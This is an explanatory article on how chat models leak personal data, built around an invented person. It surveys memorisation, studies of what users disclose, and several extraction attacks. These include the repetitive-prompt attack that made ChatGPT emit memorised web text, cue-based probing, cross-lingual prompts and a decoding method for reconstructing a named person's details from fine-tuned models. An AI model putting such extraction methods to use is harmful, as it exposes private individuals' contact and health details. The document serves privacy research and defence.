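# How chat models leak personal information, and how privacy training data is built to prevent it

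## What counts as personal information, and how a chat model comes to hold it

Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are computer programs that write replies to typed requests. They learn to do this from very large collections of text, a good deal of it about real people, and users add more in their requests. A model leaks personal information when it discloses a personal detail to someone who should not have it. A model that repeats a patient's own test results to her mentions personal data but does not leak it, because no one learns anything new.

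Ruth Pellow, an invented example, is a 52-year-old school caretaker in a small town. A charity's web page about a sponsored walk gives her name and her diagnosis, bipolar disorder, and a developer copies that page, with billions of others, to train a chat model. Her bank account number is in an old support chat with her insurer about a refund. The insurer later trains a model further on its support chats so that the model answers customers in the company's style. This morning, Ruth pasted a letter containing her insurance policy number into a chatbot for help appealing a refused claim.

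### Three routes into a model

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. After each error, training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token slightly more likely. Training doesn't store the charity's page as a document, but the weights can come to encode an exact string if it recurs often or is too unusual for any general rule to predict. This is called memorisation, and researchers have used well-chosen prompts to extract memorised names and contact details.

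The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer trains the model on example requests paired with desired answers, so that it answers questions instead of just predicting web text. Preference training then pushes it towards answers that people or a scoring model rate more highly. Ruth's support chat enters during fine-tuning, and King and Saade (2026), in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, note that models are more likely to memorise what they see late in training. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, call verbatim memorisation of pre-training data an overstated threat, but treat fine-tuning, with its smaller datasets and repeated passes, as a real one. Their argument depends on personal text being rare in the web data, so it would fit Ruth's diagnosis less well if a dozen local news sites had copied the charity's page.

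Users' conversations with chat models can also end up in training. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the May 2025 privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and concluded that all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. (Mireshghallah and Li date Anthropic's move to that default to September 2025.) The policies allowed for health data and uploaded files to be included. Under the OpenAI terms that Mireshghallah and Li quote, clicking thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer could let the company train on the whole conversation, even if the user had opted out.

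After training, the model is deployed to the public. Its weights then normally stay fixed, but its context varies. The context is everything the model receives when it answers, including the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents the system has fetched, and stored memories. Ruth's policy number appears there verbatim, so the model can repeat it without having memorised it. The number drops out of the context when the conversation ends, unless a memory feature saves it, in which case it may reappear next month in a chat about something else. Users do not always choose what is saved. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) searched the messages that preceded ChatGPT's memory entries and found that more than 95% of the entries did not follow a command such as "remember this".

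So the routes differ in who might see the detail. If it was absorbed into the weights, it can appear in responses to any user of the model, and Ruth cannot delete it. Text in the context can reach only people who receive the output of that conversation, but if the model can send e-mail or search the web, that may be more people than she expects.

### Identifying details and sensitive ones

Personally identifiable information (PII) is information that identifies a person, alone or in combination. A direct identifier, such as a passport number, an e-mail address or Ruth's account number, identifies a person by itself. An indirect identifier, or quasi-identifier, only narrows down who the person could be. Thousands of people are 52 and thousands are school caretakers, but Ruth's town probably has only one school caretaker of that age. *Chatbot Confessions*, by Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues,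 grades identifiability on four levels, from lowest to highest: details that help identify someone only in combination, attributes that many people share, details such as an employee number that identify someone only inside one organisation, and identifiers that work anywhere.

They rightly score sensitivity separately, because a detail that identifies someone may do little harm, while a more harmful one may identify the person only when combined with other information. They also score whether the writer gave an actual value. A request for help with the format of US social security numbers mentions a highly sensitive kind of data but exposes nobody. The same request with a real number in it gets their highest rating.

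Health information is sensitive because people can lose jobs, relationships and standing when it is exposed, and they cannot change it afterwards as they would a password. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lists it among the special categories that organisations may process only under narrow exceptions. The US health privacy law, HIPAA, protects it when care providers, insurers or their contractors hold it, which leaves out most of what people type into a general chatbot. Bank details are not a special category under the GDPR, but they are dangerous to expose because thieves can use them. An insurance policy number carries both kinds of risk, since it can support a fraudulent claim and the policy behind it may reveal the holder's illness.

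### Masked, pseudonymous and anonymous text

Organisations that want to keep or share such text usually alter it first, and the terms for doing so get confused. Masking replaces a detail with a placeholder, so that "Ruth Pellow, account 30481177" becomes "[NAME], account [ACCOUNTNUMBER]". Much privacy training is built from collections of text masked in this way. Pseudonymising replaces the detail with a consistent stand-in, so readers can still tell that two passages concern the same person. Before analysing their chats, Mollaeefar and colleagues used software that turned each e-mail address into a tag such as [EMAIL#A7B8C9D2], with the same address always producing the same code. Under the GDPR, pseudonymous data remain personal data, because someone holding the key or enough other information can undo the replacement.

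Under the GDPR's test, roughly as Recital 26 puts it, text is anonymous if nobody can identify the person by any means reasonably likely to be used, whatever technique was used to anonymise it. HIPAA's "Safe Harbor" rule is mostly a checklist of identifiers to delete, such as account numbers and health-plan numbers. Text can satisfy this checklist and still fail the GDPR's test. For example, if a record omits Ruth's name, town and account number but keeps her age, job and diagnosis, people who know her may still recognise her.

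Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested how well a model could infer personal details that people's messages no longer stated. They took the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, removed the messages in which a classifier found the writer stating things like age, gender or religion, and had an openly available model guess such details from the remaining messages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country of residence, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. It relied partly on stereotypes, and mistook half of the women for men. The experiment shows that many indirect identifiers remain after deleting what people state about themselves. It does not show that these people could be re-identified, since knowing that a writer is a man in India is far from enough to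 name him.

### When passing a detail on is proper

Neither sensitivity nor identifiability settles whether a disclosure is wrong. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of its setting. She describes a flow by five elements: the type of information, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, and the terms on which it is shared, which she calls the transmission principle.

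Suppose Ruth takes lithium for bipolar disorder and wants ibuprofen for a bad knee. She rightly tells the pharmacist about the lithium, because ibuprofen can raise lithium in the blood to a dangerous level. The data type is a prescription and the diagnosis behind it, Ruth is both the subject and the sender, the pharmacist is the recipient, and the terms are that the pharmacist keeps the information confidential and uses it to dispense safely. If the pharmacist then tells Ruth's employer, a head teacher, the data type and subject stay the same, but the sender, recipient and terms change, and the disclosure breaks the norms of both pharmacy and employment. Mireshghallah (2025) makes a similar point with a US social security number in *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?*, a set of lecture slides from that autumn. On a scale from −100 to +100, sharing the number rates −100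 with no context given and +100 when a person gives it to an accountant for tax purposes.

Nissenbaum's theory also applies to information that anyone can read, such as the charity's page. If a model answers a recruiter's question about Ruth by naming her disorder, it moves a detail from an appeal to sponsors into a hiring decision, and that flow needs its own justification. Under a simple division into public and private, the model would have leaked nothing. The theory is hard to apply because somebody has to decide what the norms are, and people disagree about them, especially for chatbots, which have had only a few years to acquire any. Still, a rule based only on the type of data would have to treat the pharmacist and the head teacher alike.

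### What people tell chatbots

How often do details like Ruth's turn up in real conversations? The two best-known counts give answers of 8% and over 70%.

The lower figure is from a study by Mollaeefar and colleagues in the 2026 *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*. In August 2025 they collected conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot had shared through public links. Pattern-matching software first tagged well-structured items such as e-mail addresses, then a language model running on the researchers' own machine read the user's side of each conversation. Of 100,342 conversations, 8,131 contained at least one privacy issue. About 49% of the issues involved identifiers of the user, 40% location, 4% financial details and 3% health. These are percentages of issues, not conversations, and the 327 health issues amount to about one for every 300 conversations.

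The higher figure comes from *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), which used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers keep the text. In a sample of 5,000 English conversations, a commercial PII detector from Microsoft flagged PII in over 70% of queries, even though WildChat's makers had already run one round of PII removal. Almost 15% of queries touched on a sensitive subject that PII detectors are not built to catch, such as drug use or sexual preferences.

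Most of the gap comes from what each study counted. The WildChat detector most often flagged names and organisations, regardless of context. Many WildChat users asked for stories, so the flagged names included those of fictional characters. The detector also mistook snippets of computer code for web addresses. None of the strings it labelled as international bank account numbers were bank account numbers, but most were access tokens for online services, which are also worth protecting. Mollaeefar and colleagues, by contrast, aimed to count only disclosures about private individuals and to leave out public figures and well-known places.

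The users differed as well. WildChat needed no account, and its users may have gone there for requests they did not want tied to their names, while people who shared a link had decided that someone else could read the chat. Mollaeefar and colleagues therefore call their 8% a lower bound, and their validation supports this. Three experts checked 200 conversations by hand and found an issue in 31 of the 117 that the language model had labelled clean. The sample was stratified, so this miss rate does not apply directly to all 100,342 conversations, but the true share is probably well above 8%. The breakdown is also imprecise, because the model reported location about twice as often as the experts did, largely by flagging city names alone, and missed many mentions of jobs and employers.

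*Privacy in the Era of Large Language Models* (More, 2025), a thesis by one of the WildChat study's lead authors, overstates the 70% finding. It says that more than 70% of the interactions contained "sensitive information", which is a much stronger claim than that a detector found a name. In the 2025 slides, Mireshghallah, another lead author, puts the share of queries with identifying information at 21%, which is likely closer to the share that most people would consider personal disclosures.

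Complete chat histories avoid the problem of self-selected conversations, but the results still depend on how personal information is defined. Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages from donated histories. A quarter of the flagged messages concerned work or education. About 5% concerned physical or mental health, or less than 2% of all messages. Zaman and Hoque, working with histories from the same donation project, report health data in 21% of conversations. Both results can be right, because Zaman and Hoque also count diet, exercise and sleep, and a conversation in their data averages six user messages, so it has more chances to include a symptom.

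### Exposure without the model

All these studies measure what people put into chat models, not what comes out or who causes it. News reports of "AI leaks" often concern something other than a model's answers. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews found that 302.ai, a service that resells access to many companies' models, had left a storage bucket (an online folder for files) open to the internet. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), the bucket held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, though nobody confirmed malicious access. No model disclosed any of these files, which would have been just as readable with every model switched off.

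Mireshghallah and Li put such cases in a separate class, in which the model is "not directly involved". They include the DeepSeek database that security researchers found open in January 2025, with over a million lines of logs. Advertising and analytics trackers also belong in this class. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan and Vekaria (2026) tested 20 chatbots and found that 17 passed information to at least one outside company. Three of them sent readable conversation text to a Microsoft tool that records what visitors do on a page.

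Access controls protect files in a storage bucket, and training a model to be discreet helps keep it from revealing an account number in its weights, but neither remedy fixes the other problem. Some cases involve both kinds of exposure. While checking shared chats by hand, Mollaeefar and colleagues found private details that the chatbot had supplied, in one instance because it remembered earlier conversations, and that the user then published by sharing the link. Exposed files can also end up in a model. King and Saade report that researchers have found breached datasets in training data, so chat logs left in an open bucket may later be used for pre-training.

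## How personal details in training text come back out

Most of what a model learns from the charity's page is general, such as how English sentences are structured or what a sponsored walk is. Models memorise few strings exactly, but researchers have recovered thousands of them by querying models, a technique called extraction.

### Why training stores some strings exactly

In pre-training, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and each adjustment of the weights aims to lower a number called the loss. For a document made of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, the loss is

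L(θ) = −Σ log f_θ(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where f_θ is the probability that the model, with weights θ, gave to the token that really came next. The loss reaches zero only when every correct token gets a probability of 1. As Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, point out, the optimal solution to this task is to memorise what follows every passage in the training set.

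Suppose the charity's page also gives a phone number for sponsors. The model can predict the area code from the name of the town, because thousands of other pages show the same pairing, but it has no such pattern for the last six digits. If it spreads its probability evenly over the ten possible digits, each one adds about 2.3 to the loss (the natural logarithm of 10), so the six add almost 14. If the model memorizes the number well enough to give each correct digit a 99% probability, the six add only 0.06. No general rule could reduce the loss that much, so each time training reaches the page, it moves the weights slightly towards storing the number. Billions of other documents then move the weights in other directions, and the model usually doesn't retain a number that occurs only once.

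A large model can memorise parts of its training text without predicting that text much better than new text on average. The loss of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, was only about 10% lower on its 40 gigabytes of training text than on new text, but a few thousand memorised strings barely affect an average over that much text. Many researchers used to take small gaps like this as evidence that large models hardly memorised at all.

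Carlini and colleagues found a web document in GPT-2's training data that showed how repetition affects memorisation. It listed links to Reddit threads, some a handful of times and one 359 times, and each link contained a code that no model could guess. The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, reproduced every link that occurred at least 33 times, but none of the listed ones that occurred 17 times or fewer. A medium-sized version reproduced about half of the links, and the smallest reproduced none until the researchers supplied the code, after which it completed only the link that occurred 359 times. So larger models memorise more, and repetition within a single page can be enough, such as when a phone number is repeated in the signatures of a long e-mail thread.

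Recall also depends on the prompt. GPT-2 produced 25 correct digits of pi when prompted with "3.14159" and 799 when prompted with "pi is 3.14159". Short snippets that had once made it reproduce a memorised web passage did not reliably do so again, but it reproduced nearly all the passages when the prompt contained everything that preceded them. Someone who already has half of a document can therefore extract the rest much more easily than someone who knows only a name.

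### Repeating, linking and guessing

If a model writes "ruth.pellow@gmail.com", it may be reproducing a string that followed the same words in training. Or its weights may encode the link between Ruth and her address, so that it can give the address even when a question is worded unlike anything on the original page. It may also never have seen Ruth or her address in training, and have guessed the address, rather than memorised it, by putting her name into the most common format. A correct guess still gives Ruth's address to whoever asked, although they can't tell that it is correct without sending a message.

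Researchers mostly study e-mail addresses, phone numbers and social media handles, because they can check an exact string against the training data. Ruth's diagnosis would be harder to test, because a model that answers a question about her with "bipolar disorder" may be drawing on the charity's page or may just have produced a plausible illness. The extraction rates below are for contact details and may not apply to diagnoses or bank accounts.

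### What chat training hid

To find memorised text in GPT-2, Carlini and colleagues used the model to generate 600,000 passages and looked for those it predicted with unusually high confidence. One method compared the model's predictions with ordinary file compression. If a string compresses badly but GPT-2 assigns it a high probability, the model has probably memorised it. The researchers picked 1,800 candidates with this and similar methods, searched for them on the web, and asked GPT-2's creators to check them against the training data.

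They confirmed 604 as memorised. Most were things like news headlines, error logs and software licences, but 46 named people outside the news and 32 contained contact details, half of them belonging to private individuals. GPT-2 also reproduced the usernames of six people from a chat-room conversation that appeared in just one training document. Some of the memorised text had since disappeared from its original web page, but GPT-2 could still reproduce it. Similarly, deleting the charity's page about Ruth would not change a model already trained on it.

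The count of 604 passages was limited mainly by the need to check them by hand. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, avoided hand-checking by using open models whose training data is public. They generated a billion tokens from each model and searched automatically for runs of 50 tokens that matched the training data exactly. They found between several hundred thousand and several million distinct runs per model, using essentially the same attack as before.

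ChatGPT looked much safer. Its model at the time, gpt-3.5-turbo, had gone through fine-tuning and preference training, which researchers often call alignment. Only 0.02% of the tokens it produced were part of a passage copied from the web text that Nasr and colleagues had assembled for comparison. The figure was at least 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that OpenAI had not tuned for conversation.

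The researchers then found that a certain kind of repetitive request made the chat model drop its conversational style and produce raw web text. Much of this was nonsense, but some was copied word for word. For $200 in usage fees, they collected more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They examined 15,000 of the outputs for personal information and found memorised details in 16.9%, including one person's e-mail signature with full contact details. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal information, 85.8% contained real details.

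In a follow-up test, the researchers gave the chat model the beginning of each of the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted. It completed the next 50 tokens correctly for only 3.5% of them, although it had already produced all of them under the attack. The sibling model completed 75% correctly. A tester who had tried only ordinary prompts would have concluded that the chat model had not memorized the passages. Nasr and colleagues suggest that alignment training is too short, compared with pre-training, to overwrite what the weights hold, and that it mostly changes how the model responds to a prompt.

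They reported the flaw to OpenAI in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. At that point they knew of no other commercial model with the same weakness. The later conference version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), extends the attack to Google's Gemini and adds a second one, in which the attacker fine-tunes ChatGPT to continue text instead of conversing. Newer models have since replaced the ones they attacked, so the percentages do not apply to today's chatbots. But the gap between 3.5% and 75% is a good reason not to treat a model's failure to reveal training data as evidence that it has stored none.

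### 5,000 blank e-mail headers

Models without chat training can output personal details from their training data even when the prompt contains no trick. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion weights. Its training data, a public collection called The Pile, includes a large set of internal e-mails from the collapsed energy company Enron. They prompted the model 5,000 times with an e-mail header whose sender, recipient and subject lines were empty, and let it write up to 256 tokens each time. Over three such runs, the output contained an average of 374 distinct e-mail addresses per run that appear in the Enron e-mails.

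A "distinct" address counts once, however often the model writes it. The check against the training data matters even more, because GPT-J wrote almost 5,000 different strings formatted as e-mail addresses per run, and more than nine in ten were not on the Enron list. The verified share was even lower for a smaller model, GPT-Neo-1.3B, which the researchers prompted with sentences that invite an address. It produced 1,632 address-like strings per run, 27 of which were verified, and 939 strings that looked like phone numbers, 15 of which were verified. The prompts came from Zeng and colleagues, who had reported 245 addresses from the same model without separating real from invented ones.

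A count of everything that looks like PII therefore mainly measures how well a model has learned the format. It could rise while leakage fell, if the model became better at making up addresses. The verified count underestimates leakage, because Makhlouf and colleagues could check only Enron addresses and numbers, so they counted a real address from elsewhere in The Pile as invented.

When the researchers prompted GPT-J with the opening words of real Enron e-mails from its training data, it produced 413 verified addresses, not many more than with the blank header. The blank header probably works so well because it looks like the start of a training e-mail. Real text helped more with phone numbers, raising the verified count from 76 to 180.

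Makhlouf and colleagues isolated the effect of model size by using the Pythia models, which share the same training data and design. With blank headers, the number of verified addresses rose from 1 at 70 million weights to 6 at 160 million, 88 at 410 million and 263 at 1.4 billion.

They also counted how often each address occurs in the training data, and pooled all 63 of their runs, which covered seven models and three kinds of prompt:

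| Occurrences in training data | Addresses in the data | Addresses recovered | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 76 | 0.3% |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 49 | 0.3% |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 189 | 0.7% |
| 14–49 | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% |

Repeating a personal detail in the training text hardly changes the chance that a model will reproduce it until the detail appears about a dozen times, after which the chance rises sharply. If Ruth's e-mail address appeared on one page of the charity's site, these models would be unlikely to reproduce it. If it were in the footer of every page, they would be much more likely to, even though a person reading the site would consider the address equally public in both cases.

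### How much of it is guesswork

Even a verified address may be a guess. Many Enron addresses followed the pattern first.last@enron.com, so a model that puts common names into the pattern will sometimes produce a real employee's address. Makhlouf and colleagues acknowledge this but count such guesses anyway, because a real person's contact detail is exposed either way. That is reasonable for measuring harm, but not for measuring what the model has stored. The distinction affects the remedy, since deleting Ruth's address from the training data cannot stop a model from guessing it.

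In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. For each test, they measured the cue, meaning how much of the answer the prompt already contained. They found the longest run of characters shared by the prompt and the answer, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and divided its length by the length of the answer. For e-mail addresses, they did this separately for the parts before and after the @ sign and took a weighted average. A prompt containing the name "Ruth Pellow" gives away the whole first part of ruth.pellow@gmail.com, but nothing of an address like caretaker52@gmail.com.

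Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models, with 560 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion weights, all trained on a public web collection called mC4. From this collection, they gathered names that appeared together with an e-mail address and a phone number, in 32 languages. In the first test, the prompt was the 100 tokens before the detail. The largest model correctly completed 1.08% of the e-mail addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. When it completed an e-mail address correctly, the prompt already contained 90% of the answer on average, compared with 50% when it failed. For phone numbers, the figures were 85% and 18%. The overlap in the successful cases often came from a fax number listed just before the phone number and differing by only a digit or two. When the researchers kept only prompts that contained less than half of the answer, the success rate fell to almost zero.

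The second test checked whether the model had stored a link between a person and a detail. The prompt gave the person's name, sometimes with one other detail, and the largest model supplied the right e-mail address about 0.06% of the time. Around 80% of these correct addresses were Gmail addresses, most of them built from the person's name. In languages with non-Latin scripts, the model succeeded only when the name was written in Latin letters, which would be expected if it was assembling addresses rather than recalling them.

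The contact details in another 16,826 examples did not occur in the training data, so the model could not have memorized them. Given equally strong cues, it still completed them correctly about as often as the details it had trained on.

This undermines any study that puts a name in the prompt and counts each correct address as memorised. It does not affect the results on GPT-2 and ChatGPT, because a model cannot guess a 4,000-character passage or a random identifier from cues in a short prompt. Some of the successes with strong cues may also have been memorised. The weights may well hold ruth.pellow@gmail.com even though a guess would produce the same string, and the method can only exclude such cases. Luo and colleagues did not test details that a model is trained on during fine-tuning, such as those in Ruth's support chat.

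They describe leakage without cues as negligible, which is harder to accept. When they asked the largest model for lists of phone numbers without naming anyone, it produced 2,074 real ones. These were only 0.28% of what it wrote, and an attacker without the training data would struggle to tell them from the fakes, but that is limited comfort to the people whose numbers appeared.

Luo and colleagues also tested GPT-J on the Enron e-mails. It completed 0.95% of the addresses, and the average cue was again stronger for the addresses it completed (77%) than for those it missed (55%). Their explanation fits the blank headers less well, because a blank header contains no name. The model could still have written an Enron name and then built the address from it. But guessing alone does not easily explain why the recovery rate was more than a hundred times higher for addresses that occur 50 times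 than for those that occur once. The model may write frequent names more often, which would explain part of the difference, but only a very strong preference for those names could explain all of it.

Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, used a different control and got a much higher rate. Maricato tested Pythia-6.9B on 500 documents from The Pile, 300 with an e-mail address and 200 with a phone number. For each document, Maricato gave the model the text just before the detail and drew 32 continuations, then repeated the test with text from an unrelated document. A document counted as leaked only if the model produced the exact detail after the original text but not after the unrelated text. By this measure, 83 documents (16.6%) leaked. The rate was 21.3% for e-mail addresses and 9.5% for phone numbers, and it was about three times higher in computer code and similar files than in prose.

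The control with unrelated text rules out strings that the model writes everywhere, such as a well-known company's help address. It does not rule out the guesses that worry Luo and colleagues, because the original text may contain the person's name, which the unrelated text lacks. Maricato argues that a model cannot reproduce an unseen person's identifier by chance, but the 16,826 unseen examples show that it can when the cue is strong. However, Luo and colleagues gave their models only one attempt at each detail, while Maricato allowed 32, and a detail that appears once in 32 attempts is still exposed. The true rate of memorisation in Maricato's sample is probably below 16.6%, but the phone numbers suggest that it is well above zero, since a name does not help a model guess them. Running both controls on the same documents would resolve much of the uncertainty about the rate.

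### Prompts in another language

The studies so far mostly prompted models in the language of the original text. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, tested whether that is necessary. They took English web passages from The Pile that led up to 4,695 e-mail addresses, 9,005 Twitter handles and 3,000 phone numbers, and had a language model translate the passages closely into French, Italian, Spanish and German. Then they gave seven models the original or the translation and checked whether the next thing each model wrote was the exact detail. For three of the models, the number of details recovered in English and in Italian was as follows:

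| Model | Twitter handles (English → Italian) | E-mail addresses (English → Italian) | Phone numbers (English → Italian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 548 → 501 | 329 → 192 | 388 → 103 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 591 → 439 | 328 → 204 | 285 → 58 |
| GPT-J 6B | 1,020 → 450 | 726 → 114 | 495 → 16 |

Translation reduced the recovery of personal details much less for Llama and Qwen, whose training text covered many languages, than for GPT-J, whose training text was mostly English. GPT-J is about the size of the larger Qwen model, so size alone does not explain the difference. The models are unlikely to have trained on the translations, because Nazare and colleagues searched the web for 200 translated passages per type of detail and found no copies. They could not confirm that Llama and Qwen had trained on the English originals, although the recovered details suggest that the training text included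 at least some of them.

Close wording mattered more than language. When the researchers paraphrased the passages in English, the models recovered only about a quarter to a third as many handles and e-mail addresses as with the original wording. The multilingual models recovered more from a faithful Italian translation of the English text than from an English paraphrase. Paraphrasing in another language cut the number to about a tenth.

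Nazare and colleagues did not control for cues, and translations normally leave names unchanged, so the model may have guessed some of the handles and addresses from names. Such guesses would work equally well in any language, which would help explain why handles and addresses transfer better than phone numbers. Guessing probably does not explain all the results, because the paraphrases kept the general content of the passages but recovered far fewer details. Either way, testing a multilingual model only in English may miss leaks, because a model that withholds Ruth's address in English may still supply it in Italian.

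## What changes when a model is fine-tuned on private conversations

Ruth's insurer might fine-tune a model on only a few thousand support chats, far fewer than the billions of web pages used in pre-training. But a chat about a refund can include her name, account number and the treatment she claimed for within a few lines, and a model that learns to link them can reveal her illness as well as where she banks. Unlike the information on the charity's page, none of this was public before. The insurer also trains the model on the same chats several times, which makes memorisation more likely.

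### The loss usually falls on the replies

In pre-training, every token of a document counts towards the loss. In supervised fine-tuning, developers usually leave out the user's words, because they want the model to learn to answer requests, not to write them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes two common choices for conversations with several turns: the loss covers either all of the assistant's replies or only the last one. For a single reply, the loss is

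L(θ) = −log f_θ(r | c, i)

where i is the user's request, r is the assistant's reply, and c is the rest of the context. The model reads i and c, but training does not directly push it to predict them.

Suppose Ruth asks her insurer's assistant to send a refund to her usual account, and the assistant looks up the account and replies that the money is on its way to 30481177. Nothing earlier in the chat contains the number, so training can lower the loss on those eight digits only by storing them. If Ruth had typed the number herself, the model could have copied it from her message, and memorising it would have lowered the loss much less. If the assistant had replied only that the refund would arrive by Friday, the number would not have entered the loss.

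Details that appear only in users' messages are safer, but they can still affect the weights because the model uses them to predict the replies. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, measured the difference on maths and coding questions. From a Llama model with eight billion weights, they recovered 1.90% of the training questions almost word for word when it was trained to predict whole exchanges, and 0.61% when it was trained to predict only the replies. They recovered none from the model before fine-tuning.

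The evidence on names in real hospital records is mixed. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on 26,306 German discharge summaries in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They trained it to write follow-up plans, in which they had masked all names. They then gave the model the text leading up to a name, plus the name's first letter. Five fine-tuned versions recovered an average of 14 different names, against 15 for the original model, so by this strict test fine-tuning added nothing. A looser test counted any name the model produced that appeared anywhere in the records. With the first letter in the prompt, this count fell from 3,974 different names for the original model to an average of 3,640 after fine-tuning. Without the letter, it rose from 719 to an average of 1,081, but the five versions ranged from 343 to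 2,014. The original model reached its totals without seeing the records, so many of the matches must be common names.

### Invented patients in real medical threads

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, took the more dangerous case, in which the assistant's replies contain the details. They could not use a well-known collection such as the Enron e-mails, because a model might already have memorised it in pre-training. Instead they took medical and legal questions and answers from Reddit and added invented personal details in four steps:

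1. They defined follow-up tasks that require personal details, such as finding a nearby clinic, drafting an e-mail to a doctor or answering a question about insurance cover.
2. A language model read each Reddit post and noted facts about the writer, such as age, gender, medical history and smoking. It also noted the writer's situation, which determined the follow-up task. Someone asking about medication might next look for a pharmacy, while someone who had already had a procedure might ask about insurance.
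3. The researchers created personas, each with a name, date of birth, e-mail address, phone number and home address, and assigned each post to a persona that matched it. A post by a woman who smokes could not go to a man who doesn't. Each medical persona received 2.69 posts on average and each legal persona 2.52, so the same details recurred in several conversations.
4. The language model wrote a second and third exchange to follow the original question and answer, using the task and the persona's details.

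For the insurance question, the details are the insurer (one of five real US companies), the type of plan (one of four) and a ten-digit policy number. A persona who has had knee surgery might ask whether her plan covers physiotherapy, and the reply would refer to her insurer, plan and policy number. In another task, the assistant drafts an e-mail about a claim. This adds her name and e-mail address, so the training text then links a named person to an operation and a policy.

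In Furukawa and Oprea's sample conversation, a user recovering from an appendix operation asks for an e-mail to a doctor that mentions the user's date of birth, phone number and e-mail address. The user types none of these, but the assistant supplies all three because the researchers assume the chatbot remembers its users. As with Ruth's "usual account", the conversation doesn't contain the details for the model to copy. Memorisation is probably weaker in ordinary support chats, where customers type most of their details themselves. The sample e-mail is signed "Tonya Ramos" although the user is a 31-year-old man, but this mistake matters little because the experiment only requires that a name and its details stay together.

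### Ranking guesses about a named person

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, and used the version from the fifth pass through the data, which had the lowest loss on held-out conversations. They then tried to recover cities, e-mail addresses and dates of birth, which both datasets contain. They did not test policy numbers.

The attack is hardest when the attacker knows only the person's name. The prompt is an unfinished sentence, such as "The date of birth of Ruth Pellow is", and the attacker looks for the model's most likely continuations. Common search methods discard a candidate as soon as its opening looks unlikely, which can lose the right answer. For example, "12/1" may look likelier than "12/3", even though the complete date 12/31 is likelier than 12/11. The researchers' method, COVA (coverage-aware decoding), keeps hundreds of unfinished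 candidates so that it can compare more of them as complete strings.

It makes this comparison by log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to a candidate's tokens. A large city gets a high log-likelihood for almost anyone, whether or not the person lives there. COVA can correct for this by subtracting the candidate's log-likelihood after a generic prompt that names nobody:

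score(C) = ℓ(C | prompt about the target) − ℓ(C | generic prompt)

Suppose Ruth lives in a town called Ashby, and the attacker compares it with London. With invented probabilities, the calculation is:

| Candidate | Probability after "The city of Ruth Pellow is" | Probability after "The city is" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 6% | 8% | −2.81 − (−2.53) = −0.28 |
| Ashby | 0.6% | 0.05% | −5.12 − (−7.60) = 2.48 |

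Including Ruth's name in the prompt makes Ashby twelve times as likely and London slightly less likely, which suggests that the model has linked her to Ashby. A ranking by likelihood alone would still put London first, because London is ten times as likely as Ashby after that prompt.

Furukawa and Oprea used this correction only to reorder the ten most likely cities and the twenty most likely dates. It can therefore change whether the right answer is in the top five, but not whether it is in the top 25 or 50. They did not use it for e-mail addresses, because these depend so much on the name that "The email is" gives no useful comparison.

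### How much the private chats added

Recall@N is the share of attempts in which the correct detail is among the N highest-ranked candidates. If Recall@50 for e-mail addresses is 10%, one in ten lists of 50 guesses contains the correct address, but the attacker doesn't know which lists do or which entry is correct.

Some of these hits would occur even without training on private data. Furukawa and Oprea therefore ran the same search on the model before fine-tuning and subtracted its score from that of the fine-tuned model. For the medical data, with only the name known, they got these results:

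| Detail | Recall@5 (before → after) | Recall@50 (before → after) | Increase in Recall@50, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail address | 2.54% → 4.64% | 7.88% → 15.85% | 7.97 |
| City | 0.44% → 2.48% | 11.08% → 15.74% | 4.66 |
| Date of birth | 0% → 0.10% | 0% → 0.19% | 0.19 |

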